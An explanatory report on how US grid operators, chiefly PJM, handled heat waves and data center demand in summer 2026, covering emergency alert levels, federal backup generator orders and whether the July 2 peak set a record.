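# US power grids in the summer of 2026: heat waves, data center demand and emergency measures

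## How a power grid meets a hot afternoon, and how its operator declares an emergency

In the summer of 2026, heat waves and growing demand from data centers pushed several US power grids to record or near-record load. PJM Interconnection, which runs the largest grid, declared emergencies and obtained federal permission to switch data centers to their own generators as a last resort. Load on the Texas grid reached a record 91,308 megawatts on July 22, but its operator did not declare an emergency.

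A grid operator balances electricity supply and demand across a region minute by minute. PJM serves 67 million people from the Mid-Atlantic coast to Chicago. ERCOT covers most of Texas, MISO the Midwest and part of the South, SPP the Plains, NYISO New York, and ISO-NE New England. They all measure power, the rate at which people use or produce electricity, in megawatts (MW). A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW, about the output of one large nuclear reactor.

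### Why heat strains a grid

Load is the electricity that customers are drawing at a given moment. Power plants and batteries have to deliver that amount at the same moment, because the wires store nothing. The generators on a grid spin in step and produce current that alternates 60 times a second, or 60 hertz. If load exceeds supply, the generators slow and the frequency drops. In the emergency manual that took effect on June 24, PJM (2026) gives 57.5 hertz as the level at which power stations trip off. If nothing else works, dispatchers have to cut off some customers before the frequency falls that far, to prevent an uncontrolled blackout that would affect many more.

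Hot weather raises load, mostly through air conditioning, as Hanson notes in *July 2026 heat dome events highlight environmental, situational awareness risk factors* (2026). Heat also cuts supply, because gas turbines produce less power from hot, thin air and steam plants lose output when the river water that cools them is warm. For planning, PJM assumes that a hot spell will take out 2,000 to 2,500 MW of generation in its Mid-Atlantic region and another 1,000 to 1,500 MW around Chicago, and more if the heat lasts. Transmission lines can safely carry less current on hot, sunny days because they shed the heat it generates more slowly. In Far West Texas, operators now adjust the limits on some lines for air temperature and sunshine.

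Some load varies little with temperature. PJM's *Load Forecast Report* (2026) calls the weather-sensitive part of a summer peak cooling load. A data center adds little to that part because its servers run day and night, and its total draw stays nearly constant even though its cooling equipment works harder in July. A new 500 MW data center therefore adds roughly 500 MW both on a mild April night, when air conditioners add almost nothing, and in the summer's peak hour. Heat still determines which day the peak falls on, but data centers raise the level of demand to which cooling load is added.

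### Peaks, net load and reserves

Operators and newspapers quote peak load in several ways that are not directly comparable. An instantaneous peak is the highest reading at any moment. An hourly peak is the highest average over an hour, which is a little lower. The unrestricted peak adds back an estimate of the load that customers cut because they were paid or ordered to. If meters show 160 GW while factories and shops are holding back 5 GW at the operator's request, the unrestricted peak is 165 GW. A day can therefore set a record for unrestricted peak without setting one on the other measures.

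The hour of highest load is also not always the most dangerous one. Net load is load minus wind and solar output, and the other sources have to cover it. Take an invented grid with 70 GW of gas, coal and nuclear plants in working order:

| | 5 p.m. | 8 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Load | 80 GW | 74 GW |
| Solar output | 20 GW | 1 GW |
| Wind output | 5 GW | 6 GW |
| Net load | 55 GW | 67 GW |
| Left over from the 70 GW | 15 GW | 3 GW |

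Load has fallen by 6 GW since the afternoon, but the cushion has shrunk from 15 GW to 3 GW because the sun has gone down. The same pattern occurs in Texas, where the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the United States and much of Canada, places ERCOT's riskiest hour between 8 and 9 p.m. Batteries have made that hour much safer because they can charge on midday solar power and discharge after sunset. NERC's *2026 Summer Reliability Assessment* (2026) put the chance of an emergency alert in that hour on the expected peak day in August at 0.43 percent, down from 3.1 percent a year earlier. In PJM, the riskiest hour is still the hour of peak load.

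Operators hold the generation left over beyond current load, called reserves, in case plants fail or forecasts are wrong. PJM watches its primary reserve most closely. This is the power that plants and customers can free up within ten minutes, and it must be at least enough to replace the largest single source on the system. In a readiness report for Pennsylvania's utility regulators, PJM (2026) set the requirement at 3.5 GW for the summer. The usual threat to this reserve is a forced outage, the unplanned loss of all or part of a power plant's output.

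In demand response, PJM pays customers in advance for a binding promise to cut their electricity use when it calls on them. Participants get 30, 60 or 120 minutes' notice, depending on the contract, and a call lasts at least an hour.

### The emergency ladder

Grid operators each have their own names for emergency steps, but they all report to their neighbors on a common scale, the Energy Emergency Alert (EEA). At level 1, the operator has committed every available resource and is concerned about maintaining its reserves. At level 2, it can no longer supply all the energy it expected to and has begun measures to reduce load, but it still has the minimum reserve. At level 3, it cannot maintain the minimum reserve, and blackouts are imminent or under way. PJM's steps correspond to the scale roughly as follows.

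| Step in PJM | Level | What customers notice |
|---|---|---|
| Hot weather alert and maintenance recall | None | Nothing |
| Maximum generation alert | EEA 1 | Nothing |
| Pre-emergency demand response | No new level | Enrolled customers cut their use; others notice nothing |
| Emergency demand response | EEA 2 | The same, and perhaps a public appeal to save electricity |
| Backup generator warning | No new level | Data centers get their generators ready |
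| Backup generator action | EEA 3 | Data centers switch to their own generators; people nearby may hear them |
| Voltage reduction | EEA 2 or 3 | Slightly dimmer lights, if anything |
| Manual load dump | EEA 3 | Rotating blackouts |

PJM issues alerts a day or more ahead, as forecasts. In real time, it issues warnings to tell utilities what may come next, and actions that require them to do something. Headlines about a "grid emergency" are often based on an alert alone.

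The hot weather alert is the most routine. PJM can issue one for any zone where it expects several humid days above 90 degrees Fahrenheit, or above 93 in the zones covering much of Virginia and eastern Kentucky. It may issue one at lower temperatures in spring and autumn, when many plants are down for repairs. PJM also cuts short or cancels maintenance that can wait, so that more plants and lines are in service.

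PJM then issues a maximum generation alert if it expects to need either demand response or the last part of plant capacity, which owners reserve for emergencies. The alert is meant for the industry. PA Environment Daily's *PJM Interconnection* (2026) reposted a May 19 PJM notice aimed at the owners of plants and transmission lines, who then decide what maintenance or testing they can postpone. The alert automatically triggers EEA 1, so PJM can declare an EEA 1 based only on the next day's forecast.

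On the day, PJM first recalls power it has been exporting, where the contracts allow. It then uses demand response in two stages, which differ more in legal label than in effect. The pre-emergency stage does not raise the alert level. The emergency stage triggers EEA 2, and PJM advises utilities to consider asking the public to conserve. MISO must declare an emergency before it can use any demand response, so an emergency declaration in the Midwest may correspond to a step that PJM takes without declaring one.

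An actual shortage begins when the primary reserve drops below its requirement. PJM then issues a primary reserve warning. It can order plants to run above their normal maximum output and buy emergency power from any available seller. Utilities switch off unneeded lights and equipment in their own offices. If a sudden failure leaves no time for these steps, PJM calls up every plant and all demand response at once with a single order.

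The next two steps were new in June 2026, and PJM can use them only with an emergency order from the US Energy Secretary. In a backup generator warning, PJM tells utilities how many megawatts of data center and other large load it may need to move onto on-site generators. In a backup generator action, PJM tells utilities to move the load, and the large users have 15 minutes to switch. The American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, describes the action as a step for when PJM has exhausted all available generation and load management. PJM declares EEA 3 at the same time as the action, as a warning that blackouts may follow, so EEA 3 can be in force while every household still has power.

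Voltage reduction, commonly called a brownout, comes after that. Utilities lower the voltage on local lines by 5 percent, and many appliances draw a little less power. Recent tests cut load by only 0.7 percent, which would be about 1.1 GW on a day with 156 GW of load. PJM holds this measure back because the relief counts toward reserves.

The last step is the manual load dump, the industry's name for deliberate blackouts. Utilities have five minutes to disconnect the amount of load PJM assigns them. Their plans must give priority to hospitals, police and fire stations, emergency call centers, wastewater plants and the equipment that keeps gas flowing to power stations. Where possible, utilities rotate the outages among neighborhoods. If only some zones are short of capacity, only those zones lose power. PJM's last load dump for lack of capacity was in the winter freeze of 1994.

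Dispatchers may skip steps, change their order, or take several at once in a crisis. A separate set of similar steps is used for overloaded lines and applies only to the affected area. These steps do not trigger an EEA, even if customers there lose power.

### What operators expected before the season

PJM's *Summer Outlook 2026* (2026), published on May 7, forecast a peak of about 156.4 GW in typical summer weather, against about 180.2 GW of generation and 7.8 GW of contracted demand response. That margin was comfortable for a typical summer, but demand had gone higher before. It reached 161.3 GW in June 2025, and the all-time record, from 2006, was 165.6 GW.

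PJM also planned for 169.1 GW, a load with about a one-in-ten chance of occurring. In planning slides for the same date, PJM (2026) subtracted 12.8 GW for outages and 1.5 GW for firm exchanges with neighbors from the 180.2 GW of generation. That leaves 165.9 GW, which is 9.5 GW more than the typical peak and 3.2 GW less than the extreme one. About 6.7 GW of demand response would close the gap and restore the 3.5 GW primary reserve. PJM therefore planned from the start to call on demand response in a very hot summer, and a call would not by itself mean that something had gone wrong. But the plan left little room for outages beyond the 12.8 GW, and it depended on plants that were still open only because of federal orders or special reliability contracts.

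NERC left the plants under federal orders out of its own calculation. Its margins show how much capacity each operator had above forecast peak load, as a percentage of that load:

| Operator | Before outages | After typical outages | Extreme load and outages |
|---|---|---|---|
| PJM | 26.2 | 16.1 | 3.8 |
| MISO | 31.1 | 21.6 | 3.8 |
| SPP | 26.8 | 21.4 | 3.8 |
| NYISO | 34.2 | 15.0 | 7.5 |
| ISO-NE | 14.0 | 4.0 | −0.9 |
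| ERCOT | 67.9 | 60.2 | 20.4 |

New England is the only one of the six below zero. It normally imports around 3,000 MW at a summer peak but had firm commitments for only 409 MW. The rest depends on neighbors having power to spare, which is least likely when the same heat wave covers them all. PJM, which has traditionally helped in such weather, warned in its outlook that it would have less to export.

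The Texas margin depends on which peak forecast is used. ERCOT told its board at the start of June that load might reach 92.2 GW, which Washington Examiner's *Texas grid operators project confidence despite anticipated record demand* (2026) puts 7.8 percent above the 2023 record. The 2025 peak was 83.7 GW, according to Axios' *Texas grid braces for record summer demand* (2026). Woodfin (2026), ERCOT's head of system operations, wrote more cautiously in *2026 Summer Weather and Operations Outlook* that the grid "may surpass" its record. NERC's assessment, a few weeks older, shows the Texas forecast falling by 1.9 GW, which it attributes to the tendency of large computing loads to cut back at peak times. Its percentages imply a peak near 81 GW. If the peak were 92.2 GW, the same plants would leave a margin of around 40 percent instead of 68. That is still ample, but much of it is solar capacity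 that is gone by the riskiest hour.

NERC expected peak demand across all the areas it assesses to be 11 GW higher than its forecasts for 2025. That figure includes Canada, though press reports often gave it as a US figure. The total was about 865 GW, according to Utility Dive (2026), which makes the increase 1.3 percent. Bloomberg's *Slow Data Center Hookups Offer US Power Grids Summer Relief* (2026) reported that the increase would have been larger if data centers had connected on schedule. Capacity grew far more, by 58.5 GW, and solar and batteries made up over half of that. FERC, the federal energy regulator, reached much the same conclusion as NERC. Its *Summer 2026 Assessment* (2026) found reserves adequate everywhere under normal conditions.

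NERC was more worried about the weeks before summer. Plants shut down for maintenance in spring because load is usually low then, and March 2026 had been the warmest March in the contiguous United States in 132 years of records. NERC warned that if heat came early again, too many of those plants could still be out of service.

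## May and June 2026: early heat in the Mid-Atlantic and the Carolinas

The early heat that NERC had warned about arrived between May 18 and May 20, when temperatures reached 97 degrees in Philadelphia and 96 in Richmond while many power plants were still down for spring repairs. *Hot Weather Operations*, by PJM's senior manager for dispatch (Dajewski, 2026), puts the peak load at 136,222 MW, at 5 p.m. on May 19. It was the second-highest May peak in more than a decade, but about 20 GW below the peak PJM expected in a typical summer. PJM nevertheless declared an EEA 1 on all three days, called on demand response on two of them, and obtained federal permission to move data centers onto their own generators.

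### A moderate peak with 40 GW of generation out of service

On May 14, PJM recalled all plants on maintenance outages because it expected hot weather, and gave them until the start of May 18 to return, according to its operations log for the month (PJM, 2026). It would count any that stayed out longer as forced outages. PJM did not recall plants on planned outages, which are long overhauls that owners schedule well in advance, but asked how quickly each could return.

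Many could not come back in time. In *Request for Emergency Order Under Federal Power Act, Section 202(c)*, PJM's head of operations, Bryson (2026), told the Energy Secretary on May 17 that PJM expected 40.4 GW of outages the next day. PJM's notice, reposted by PA Environment Daily, forecast peaks of 135,961 MW for May 19 and 119,103 MW for May 20. Utility Dive's *PJM gets emergency approval to curtail data centers, large loads* (2026) lists the same two figures after a peak of 134,027 MW, but starts the three-day series on Tuesday, May 19, so 134,027 MW must be the forecast for May 18. The table compares the May 18 figures with those in PJM's summer plan, before any exchanges with neighboring grids.

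| | May 18 | Typical summer peak |
|---|---|---|
| Generating capacity | 180.2 GW | 180.2 GW |
| Out of service | 40.4 GW | 12.8 GW |
| Forecast load | 134.0 GW | 156.4 GW |
| Left over | 5.8 GW | 11.0 GW |

Load was 22 GW lower than at a typical summer peak, but spare capacity was only about half as large. That amount is consistent with Bryson's letter, which put expected reserves at less than 5.8 GW. This was more than the 3.5 GW of primary reserve PJM requires in summer, but Bryson wrote that it was too little to meet the separate reserve requirement PJM applies when it schedules plants a day ahead.

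Utility Dive described all 40 GW as planned outages, but some of it was probably due to breakdowns. According to *System Operations Report* (Smith and Kimmel, 2026), PJM's forced outages averaged 11.9 GW over the previous 13 months, and its total outages averaged 35.1 GW. PJM therefore had only about 5 GW more out of service on May 18 than average.

The load forecast was accurate once the heat had set in, and the May 19 peak came within 0.2 percent of it. PJM met part of the load with imports. The trade site Energy Central, without naming a source, put them at over 5.5 GW during the evening peak, the most for that date since 2016. Of the three days, Smith and Kimmel list a reserve shortage only on May 18, for two five-minute intervals in the afternoon, when bad weather had put wind generation out of service.

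### The transmission limit into the Baltimore, Washington and Virginia zones

In May, supply was tightest in three neighboring zones: Baltimore Gas and Electric (BGE), Pepco, which serves Washington and its Maryland suburbs, and Dominion, which covers much of Virginia and part of North Carolina. Spare capacity elsewhere could help them only if transmission lines could deliver it. For May 20, PJM's forecast load had dropped by almost 17 GW, and PJM lifted the EEA 1 everywhere except in these zones.

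In hot weather the three zones rely on power from elsewhere in PJM. Operators have to leave spare capacity on the lines that bring it in, because when one line fails, its power shifts at once to the others.

A hypothetical area has 20 GW of load, 13 GW of working power plants and lines that could physically bring in 9 GW. Operators limit imports to 7 GW in case a line fails, which leaves the area with exactly the power it needs. If a 1 GW plant inside the area breaks down, the area is 1 GW short, even if plants in Ohio have 10 GW to spare. Running those plants harder would risk overloading the lines, so operators have to find more generation inside the area or cut load there.

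Transmission owners also do maintenance in spring, which tightened the main constraint, the amount of power the lines could carry. PJM got some owners to postpone work or return lines to service early. It also issued a low voltage alert, which gives utilities time to raise the voltage on their systems so that the lines can transfer more power.

When the failure of one piece of equipment would overload another or push voltage too low, PJM can warn the local utility to be ready to cut load if that failure occurs. Dajewski counted 43 of these warnings during the May heat. They covered a line between Pennsylvania and the Baltimore zone, a line at Gainesville in Northern Virginia and several large transformers. In most cases, PJM logged that neither generation nor switching could solve the problem, so cutting load was the only remedy.

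PJM issued some of its Northern Virginia warnings at hours when air conditioners use relatively little power, so hot afternoons do not account for all of them. These warnings covered lines around Ashburn, in the middle of the region's data center cluster. One for the line between the Beco and Paragon Park substations began at 5:43 a.m. on Memorial Day, and another for the same connection was in force day and night from May 26 to June 1. In its June log, PJM (2026) recorded three more Virginia warnings shortly before 2 a.m. on June 26. This timing is consistent with the steady power demand of data centers, but lines out for repair may also have contributed, and the logs do not separate these causes.

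Because of the limit, PJM also depends on old plants inside the area. In a second *Request for Emergency Order Under Federal Power Act, Section 202(c)*, Bryson (2026) wrote that PJM had relied in mid-May on Wagner Unit 4, a 397 MW oil-fired unit south of Baltimore that dates from 1972. Its owner had planned to retire it in 2025, but PJM objected that the grid first needed transmission upgrades. When load in the BGE zone passes about 6.2 GW, PJM needs the unit even with every line in service. An environmental limit caps its running time, and by the morning of May 21 the unit had 28 hours left for the year.

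PJM's other remedy was demand response, which it activated zone by zone. It totaled about 710 MW across the three zones, less than the output of two units like Wagner 4. PJM's *Estimated Demand Response Activity* (2026) shows that most participating customers had to cut their electricity use from 4 p.m. to 9 p.m. on May 18 and from 2 p.m. to 9:30 p.m. on May 19. The cuts reduced the load on the lines and saved running hours at plants that PJM expected to need over the next two days.

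Central Ohio had a similar but smaller problem. Outages on its 345-kilovolt network had congested the remaining lines, and on May 19 PJM called on another 110 MW of demand response around Columbus.

### How close PJM came to using the backup generation order

The federal order of May 18 allowed PJM, through May 20, to move data centers and other large users onto their own generators as a last resort. PJM did not use this authority, but Dajewski concluded that it would have had to if the three zones had lost one large generator or one critical piece of transmission equipment.

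That is a thin margin, because breakdowns are routine and operators aim to run a grid so that it can lose any single plant or line without cutting off customers. The zones were at EEA 1, the lowest level, but a single failure could have brought them close to EEA 3.

PJM still had one substantial measure available, the emergency stage of demand response, which draws on customers with on-site generators whose permits let them run only after an EEA 2. Bryson had told the Energy Secretary that PJM would exhaust nearly all such measures before turning to data centers, so Dajewski evidently did not expect them to be enough. That conclusion is hard to check because the review does not estimate how many megawatts short the zones would have been. PJM had also requested the order, which gave it some reason to stress the need. Later events make the claim more plausible, however. On the evening of July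 2, constraints and plant outages in the same three zones led PJM to issue a backup generator warning, according to the regional reliability organization ReliabilityFirst (2026).

### June 11–12: an emergency order for the Carolinas

The next heat wave stretched from South Carolina to Maine. New York's grid operator prepared to activate its emergency demand response program, and New England's grid operator declared "abnormal conditions" (Bloomberg, via Insurance Journal, 2026). The federal government intervened in the Carolinas, where Duke Energy's two utilities, Duke Energy Carolinas and Duke Energy Progress, balance their own grids outside PJM.

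Duke Energy's *Request for Emergency Order Under Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act* (2026) went to the Energy Secretary on June 11. The company forecast highs up to 101 degrees, as much as 11 degrees above normal, during a severe drought. Nights would stay in the 70s, so air conditioners would keep running and load would build from one day to the next. Duke expected peaks of about 21.3 GW and 13.3 GW at two of its utilities on Friday, June 12.

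Duke was concerned that environmental permits might force some plants to limit their output when power was needed most. Many gas turbines use water or ammonia to reduce nitrogen oxide emissions. If these controls fail, a plant may have to reduce its output to stay within its permit. The devices that filter particles from exhaust can also develop faults when a plant runs at full output for a long time in the heat. Repairs were also a factor, as they had been in PJM a few weeks earlier. Some units were just returning from planned outages, and Duke thought they might need more time to start up than their permits allowed.

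The company expected to cut demand by more than 400 MW and could cut up to 800 MW more, through measures such as appeals to the public, payments to customers and lower voltage. It had also secured roughly 1.7 to 2.2 GW of additional supply. It warned that it might have to cut off some customers even with a federal order.

The Department of Energy issued *Order 202-26-27* (2026) at 3:29 p.m. the same day, and it took effect half an hour later. The order let the listed plants run at maximum output until 10 p.m. on June 12, even if that exceeded the limits in their permits. The Secretary must find that an emergency exists before issuing such an order, and in this case based the finding on forecasts. Duke had to report each day which units had used the permission. The Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026) page for the order contains Duke's application, supporting letters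 and the order itself, but none of those reports, so it is unclear whether any plant exceeded its permit.

### Price spikes in Virginia without a declared shortage

PJM took fewer emergency steps on June 11 and 12 than it had in May, even though it expected much more load. The American Public Power Association reported on June 9 that PJM had forecast 146.9 GW for June 11, almost 11 GW above the May peak, and 140.8 GW for June 12. PJM's log shows a hot weather alert for the Mid-Atlantic and Dominion regions, but no EEA and no call for demand response. The most likely reason is that more plants had finished their spring repairs.

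Prices still rose sharply. PJM's real-time price passed $1,300 per megawatt-hour late on June 11. In an updated story, Bloomberg (2026) put the spike at more than $1,400 in the zone that includes Northern Virginia's "data center alley" and part of North Carolina. In the day-ahead market, where buyers and sellers fix prices the day before delivery, the region's price for 3 p.m. on June 12 reached $770.

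Such a spike can occur in one zone because PJM calculates a separate price for each location, based on the cost of supplying one more megawatt-hour there. When the lines into a zone reach their limit, no more cheap power can come in from outside, and the price reflects the cost of a more expensive plant that can relieve the overload. Prices can also jump across all of PJM when reserves fall short. But the July edition of *System Operations Report* (Smith and Kimmel, 2026) lists reserve shortages only on June 2, 17 and 29.

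Congestion is therefore the more likely cause. On June 11 alone, PJM issued ten new warnings for lines and transformers in the Dominion zone, including two lines at Ashburn, one at Gainesville and one into Loudoun. For all ten, PJM said that only cutting load would help if the failure it warned of occurred. Heat had also reduced how much power the equipment could carry. PJM limited one of the Ashburn lines to 1,571 megavolt-amperes (a measure of total electrical loading) on June 12, compared with 1,633 on May 22.

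The spike was too short to raise the month's average much. PJM's *Markets Report* (2026) gives an average real-time price of $61 per megawatt-hour for June, down from $68 a year earlier. The transmission limit has a more lasting effect on day-ahead prices. The property and energy consultancy CBRE (2026) found that day-ahead congestion costs in the BGE and Pepco zones tripled in the first half of 2026 compared with 2025. They averaged about $14 per megawatt-hour more than in western PJM, even excluding the January winter storm.

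## July 1–5: record demand on the PJM grid

PJM's highest load of the summer came at the start of July. A heat wave built up over the Midwest on June 29 and moved east. On Thursday, July 2, the average temperature across PJM's territory, weighted by electricity use, reached 97 degrees. *June Hot Weather Operations* (Dajewski, 2026) lists that as an all-time high.

To prepare, PJM recalled plants from maintenance outages on June 25 and gave them until the start of June 29 to return. On June 30, the Department of Energy issued two emergency orders at PJM's request. One let plants exceed the limits in their environmental permits, and the other let PJM move data centers onto their own generators. PJM also declared an EEA 1 for July 1 and later extended it day by day through July 3. Load peaked at 161.6 GW on July 1, more than on any day in 2025, but PJM did not call on demand response.

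### July 2, hour by hour

On Thursday PJM started calling on demand response six hours before the peak. In the July operations log, PJM recorded the first call at 11:30 a.m., to customers who get two hours' notice. A second call at 12:30 p.m. went to those who get one hour's notice, so both groups had to start cutting their power use at 1:30 p.m. PJM called customers who get 30 minutes' notice last, starting with the eastern ones at 3:45 p.m. and then the western ones an hour later (Baker, 2026, *Hot Weather Operations and Load Management Events, July 2-3*). All of these were pre-emergency calls, so the alert level stayed at EEA 1.

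Then, at around 5 p.m., some generators tripped offline as load was nearing its peak. McLaughlin (2026), in *Largest US power grid PJM orders emergency curbs as electricity use*, described a sharp and sudden drop in generation that forced PJM to call on peaker plants, expensive units that run only when supply is short. PJM took four emergency steps in 36 minutes:

| Start | Step | Area | End |
|---|---|---|---|
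| 5:00 p.m. | Emergency demand response and EEA 2 | All of PJM | 9:00 p.m. |
| 5:18 p.m. | Maximum generation action | Mid-Atlantic and southern regions | 8:40 p.m. |
| 5:32 p.m. | Backup generator warning | Mid-Atlantic and southern regions | 8:20 p.m. |
| 5:36 p.m. | Order to deploy all resources | BGE, Pepco and Dominion zones | 8:30 p.m. |

The first step came too late to have its full effect at the peak. Measured load was highest at 5:55 p.m., but emergency demand response customers with one or two hours' notice did not have to cut their use until 6 or 7 p.m.

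The 5:36 order removed that delay in the three zones around Baltimore, Washington and Virginia. All demand response customers there had to cut their power use immediately, and every available plant had to run at full output.

The backup generator warning covered a wide area, but the problems were in the same three zones, according to a PJM statement of July 10 reported by Micek (2026). PJM never followed the warning with an action, so it ordered no data centers onto backup power. FactSet's *Heat Wave Drives Near Record Load in PJM* (2026) lists "asking data centers to self-supply during the peak" as a measure PJM used, but PJM only told large users that it might have to ask. PJM ordered no blackouts, and its July log contains no voltage reduction.

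PJM released the last demand response customers at 9:30 p.m. By then, those who had started at 1:30 p.m. had been cutting their use for eight hours.

### July 3: lower load, more heat in the east

Load was lower on Friday, July 3, the public holiday for Independence Day, but PJM acted earlier than on Thursday. It sent the first demand response notices at 11 a.m. and declared an EEA 2 at 2 p.m., three hours sooner. The American Public Power Association reported that the purpose was to increase reserves before the evening peak.

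PJM issued a second warning despite the early start. At 5:03 p.m. it ordered plants in the BGE, Pepco and Dominion zones to raise output to their emergency maximum, and at 5:22 p.m. it issued a backup generator warning for the Dominion zone alone. Both measures ended at 7:50 p.m.

| | July 1 | July 2 | July 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak load in PJM's review | 161.6 GW | 168.3 GW | 159.4 GW |
| Generation out of service at the peak | 14.9 GW | 18.4 GW | 18.1 GW |
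| Expected demand response | Not called | 6.1 GW | 5.0 GW |
| Highest alert level | EEA 1 | EEA 2 | EEA 2 |
| High in Chicago | 95°F | 94°F | 86°F |
| High in Richmond | 93°F | 96°F | 98°F |

The July 2 peak in this table includes an estimate of the load that demand response removed, but the July 3 figure may not.

The temperatures help explain why PJM needed a warning even though load was lower. Chicago cooled by 8 degrees on July 3, which reduced total load on the grid. But Richmond and Washington, which are in zones that depend on power from elsewhere, became slightly hotter. Outages had also hardly improved since Thursday. The expected demand response was smaller, probably because many participating businesses had closed for the holiday and had less load to cut.

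PJM told the three zones that it might call on demand response again on July 4, but it did not have to. Thunderstorms cooled the region over the weekend, and the last hot weather alert expired on the night of July 5.

### Did July 2 break the 2006 record?

PJM's record before this summer was 165,563 MW, set on August 2, 2006. Measured load on July 2 peaked almost 3 GW lower, at 162,713 MW, but customers were cutting their use at the time. PJM expected those cuts to total about 6,113 MW. It put the peak without them at 168,158 MW, which would be a record by 2,595 MW.

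Reports differed mainly because they used different measures. FactSet compared measured load with the old record and wrote that demand "fell short of setting a new peak", but added that July 2 would almost certainly have set one without demand response. Storrow (2026) was more cautiously titled *Extreme heat pushed electricity demand to near record levels*. The clean energy trade group Advanced Energy United reported the unrestricted peak as a new record without mentioning that the figure was preliminary. On July 3, PJM had said only that load had "likely" passed the record. Measured load alone would rank third on PJM's preseason list of top summer peaks (PJM, 2026).

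Adding 6,113 MW to the measured peak of 162,713 MW gives 168,826 MW, not PJM's unrestricted peak of 168,158 MW. The figures probably differ because the measured peak was an instantaneous reading, while the unrestricted peak is an average for the hour from 5 to 6 p.m. Subtracting 6,113 MW from the unrestricted peak gives an hourly average of 162,045 MW. Energy GPS's *PJM's Summer Search* (2026) gives a similar figure for metered demand, 162.2 GW.

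*PJM anticipates new peak demand record as heat wave tests power* (DiGangi, 2026) notes that the 2006 record is an hourly figure, so an hourly average is also the right basis for comparison. It is less clear whether the 2006 figure of 165,563 MW includes the load that customers gave up that day. An American Public Power Association article on PJM's January load forecast put the 2006 record at 166,929 MW. PJM's forecast uses unrestricted peaks, so the higher number is probably the 2006 peak with those cuts added back. If so, demand on July 2 exceeded it by only 1,229 MW.

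The bigger uncertainty is how much customers actually reduced their electricity use. The 6,113 MW figure is the total reduction that the companies enrolling demand response customers told PJM to expect, averaged from 10 a.m. to 10 p.m. Some of that reduction was not yet required at the peak, because emergency customers with longer notice periods had until 6 or 7 p.m. in most zones.

Demand response had also done badly in summer 2025. PJM's *Load Management and PRD Event Performance* (2025) reports that six calls totaling about 30 hours produced 67 percent of the promised cuts, compared with 103 percent in tests. In S&P Global's *Summer power demand response performance in PJM 'well below' historic levels* (2025), PJM's manager for demand response operations said performance had historically been "north of 90%" but could not yet explain the drop.

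The record depends on this percentage. The table starts from an hourly load of 162,045 MW and adds back different shares of the expected 6,113 MW.

| Share of expected cuts delivered | Unrestricted peak | Against 165,563 MW | Against 166,929 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 168.2 GW | Record | Record |
| 80 percent | 166.9 GW | Record | About level |
| 67 percent | 166.1 GW | Record | No record |
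| 58 percent | 165.6 GW | About level | No record |
| 50 percent | 165.1 GW | No record | No record |

The low percentages are plausible. PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, found similar ones for January 25, 2026, when PJM called on demand response in the BGE, Pepco and Dominion zones during a cold spell. PJM calculated a performance of about 100 percent. The monitor's *January 25, 2026, Pre-Emergency Load Management Performance FAQ* (2026) gives 58 percent in one place and about 50 percent in another.

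PJM and the monitor measure a customer's cut from different starting points. PJM subtracts metered load from the customer's contribution to earlier peaks, which is also the basis for the customer's capacity charges. The monitor subtracts metered load from an estimate of what the customer would have used at that hour without the call. Under PJM's method, a shop that closes on Sundays would therefore have received full credit on Sunday, January 25, without reducing anything.

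PJM also records a reduction of zero for any customer whose load is above its usual peak, which hides increases. The monitor gives the example of two customers who normally use 15 MW each and have promised to cut to nothing. One drops to 10 MW and the other rises to 25 MW. PJM would count a cut of 5 MW, or 17 percent of the promised 30 MW, while the monitor would count minus 17 percent because together the customers use 5 MW more than normal.

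The monitor thinks many customers cannot deliver their promised cuts in extreme cold, which is weak evidence about July. But the accounting problem applies in any season, and it could inflate the July 2 record if PJM uses the same method to decide how much load to add back. Customers also had little to lose by not responding on July 2 or 3, because PJM fines poor performance only during certain officially declared shortage periods, and neither day included one. A penalty for other calls takes effect in June 2028, at half the usual rate. The monitor argues that a customer could ignore every call, pay these fines and still make a profit.

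PJM now calls on these customers much more often. It used demand response on eight days from 2015 through 2024, and on 15 days between the start of 2025 and mid-October 2026.

A PJM spokesperson told Micek that verifying the record would take 60 days, and the companies had until September 14 to submit their meter data. On October 15, PJM's head of system operations still called the July 2 peak "preliminary." *Providing Reliable Electricity in a New Reality* (Souder, 2026) gives it as approximately 168,000 MW. A new record remains likely on PJM's usual comparison with 165,563 MW, since even a repeat of customers' poor 2025 performance would be enough. For the peak to exceed 166,929 MW, customers would have had to deliver about 80 percent.

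### Why the margin was thin

Load on July 2 stayed just within the extreme case in PJM's summer plan, but outages exceeded it. PJM had 18.4 GW out of service at the peak. It had assumed 12.8 GW, the average for the ten highest-load summer days of the past three years.

| | Planned extreme case | July 2 peak |
|---|---|---|
| Generating capacity | 180,219 MW | 180,219 MW |
| Out of service | 12,767 MW | 18,363 MW |
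| Load before demand response | 169,128 MW | 168,158 MW |
| Shortfall before demand response | 1,676 MW | 6,302 MW |

The table leaves out trade with neighboring grids. By these figures, the 6,113 MW of expected demand response would have covered nearly the whole shortfall but left nothing for reserves, yet PJM had reserves that evening. Part of the difference probably came from wind and solar farms, which can produce more than the capacity PJM credits them with, and part from plants running above their normal maximum. About 3.25 GW also came from units that exceeded their permit limits under the federal order.

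Outages were 3.5 GW higher on Thursday, July 2, than at Wednesday's peak, an increase equal to PJM's primary reserve requirement for the summer. Underlying demand also rose by about 6.6 GW, leaving PJM about 10 GW worse off than on Wednesday.

The strain also lasted well past the peak. At 5:55 p.m., wind and solar were supplying about 13.7 GW, and net load was 148,990 MW. Net load kept rising as the sun went down and reached 153,498 MW, so other sources had to supply about 4.5 GW more than at the load peak, when plants had already broken down. Total load was below its peak by then, so wind and solar output must have fallen by more than 4.5 GW. NERC had expected PJM's riskiest hour to be the peak in load, but on July 2 the later hour was arguably as dangerous. PJM kept all of its emergency steps in force until after 8 p.m.

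PJM could not count on its neighbors to make up the difference, because they were also in the heat wave and usually bought power from PJM. During the heat wave, PJM cut about 26,500 megawatt-hours of exports, including roughly 4,000 megawatt-hours of firm exports, which normally have the highest transmission priority. Hanson reports that these cuts made PJM a net importer for a time on July 3 and 4.

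PJM also had to cut about 12,200 megawatt-hours of imports, even though it was short of power, because some of that electricity would have flowed over transmission lines that were already at their limit. These lines, known as the AP South interface, carry electricity from the west toward Washington and Virginia.

The bottleneck was the same as in May, but load was higher. PJM warned utilities 68 times during the week to be ready to cut load if a particular line or transformer failed, up from 43 times in the May heat. It issued 28 of the warnings on July 2, half of them in the Dominion zone. Six of the Dominion warnings came between 5:00 and 5:27 p.m., and for each one PJM logged that neither generation nor switching could help.

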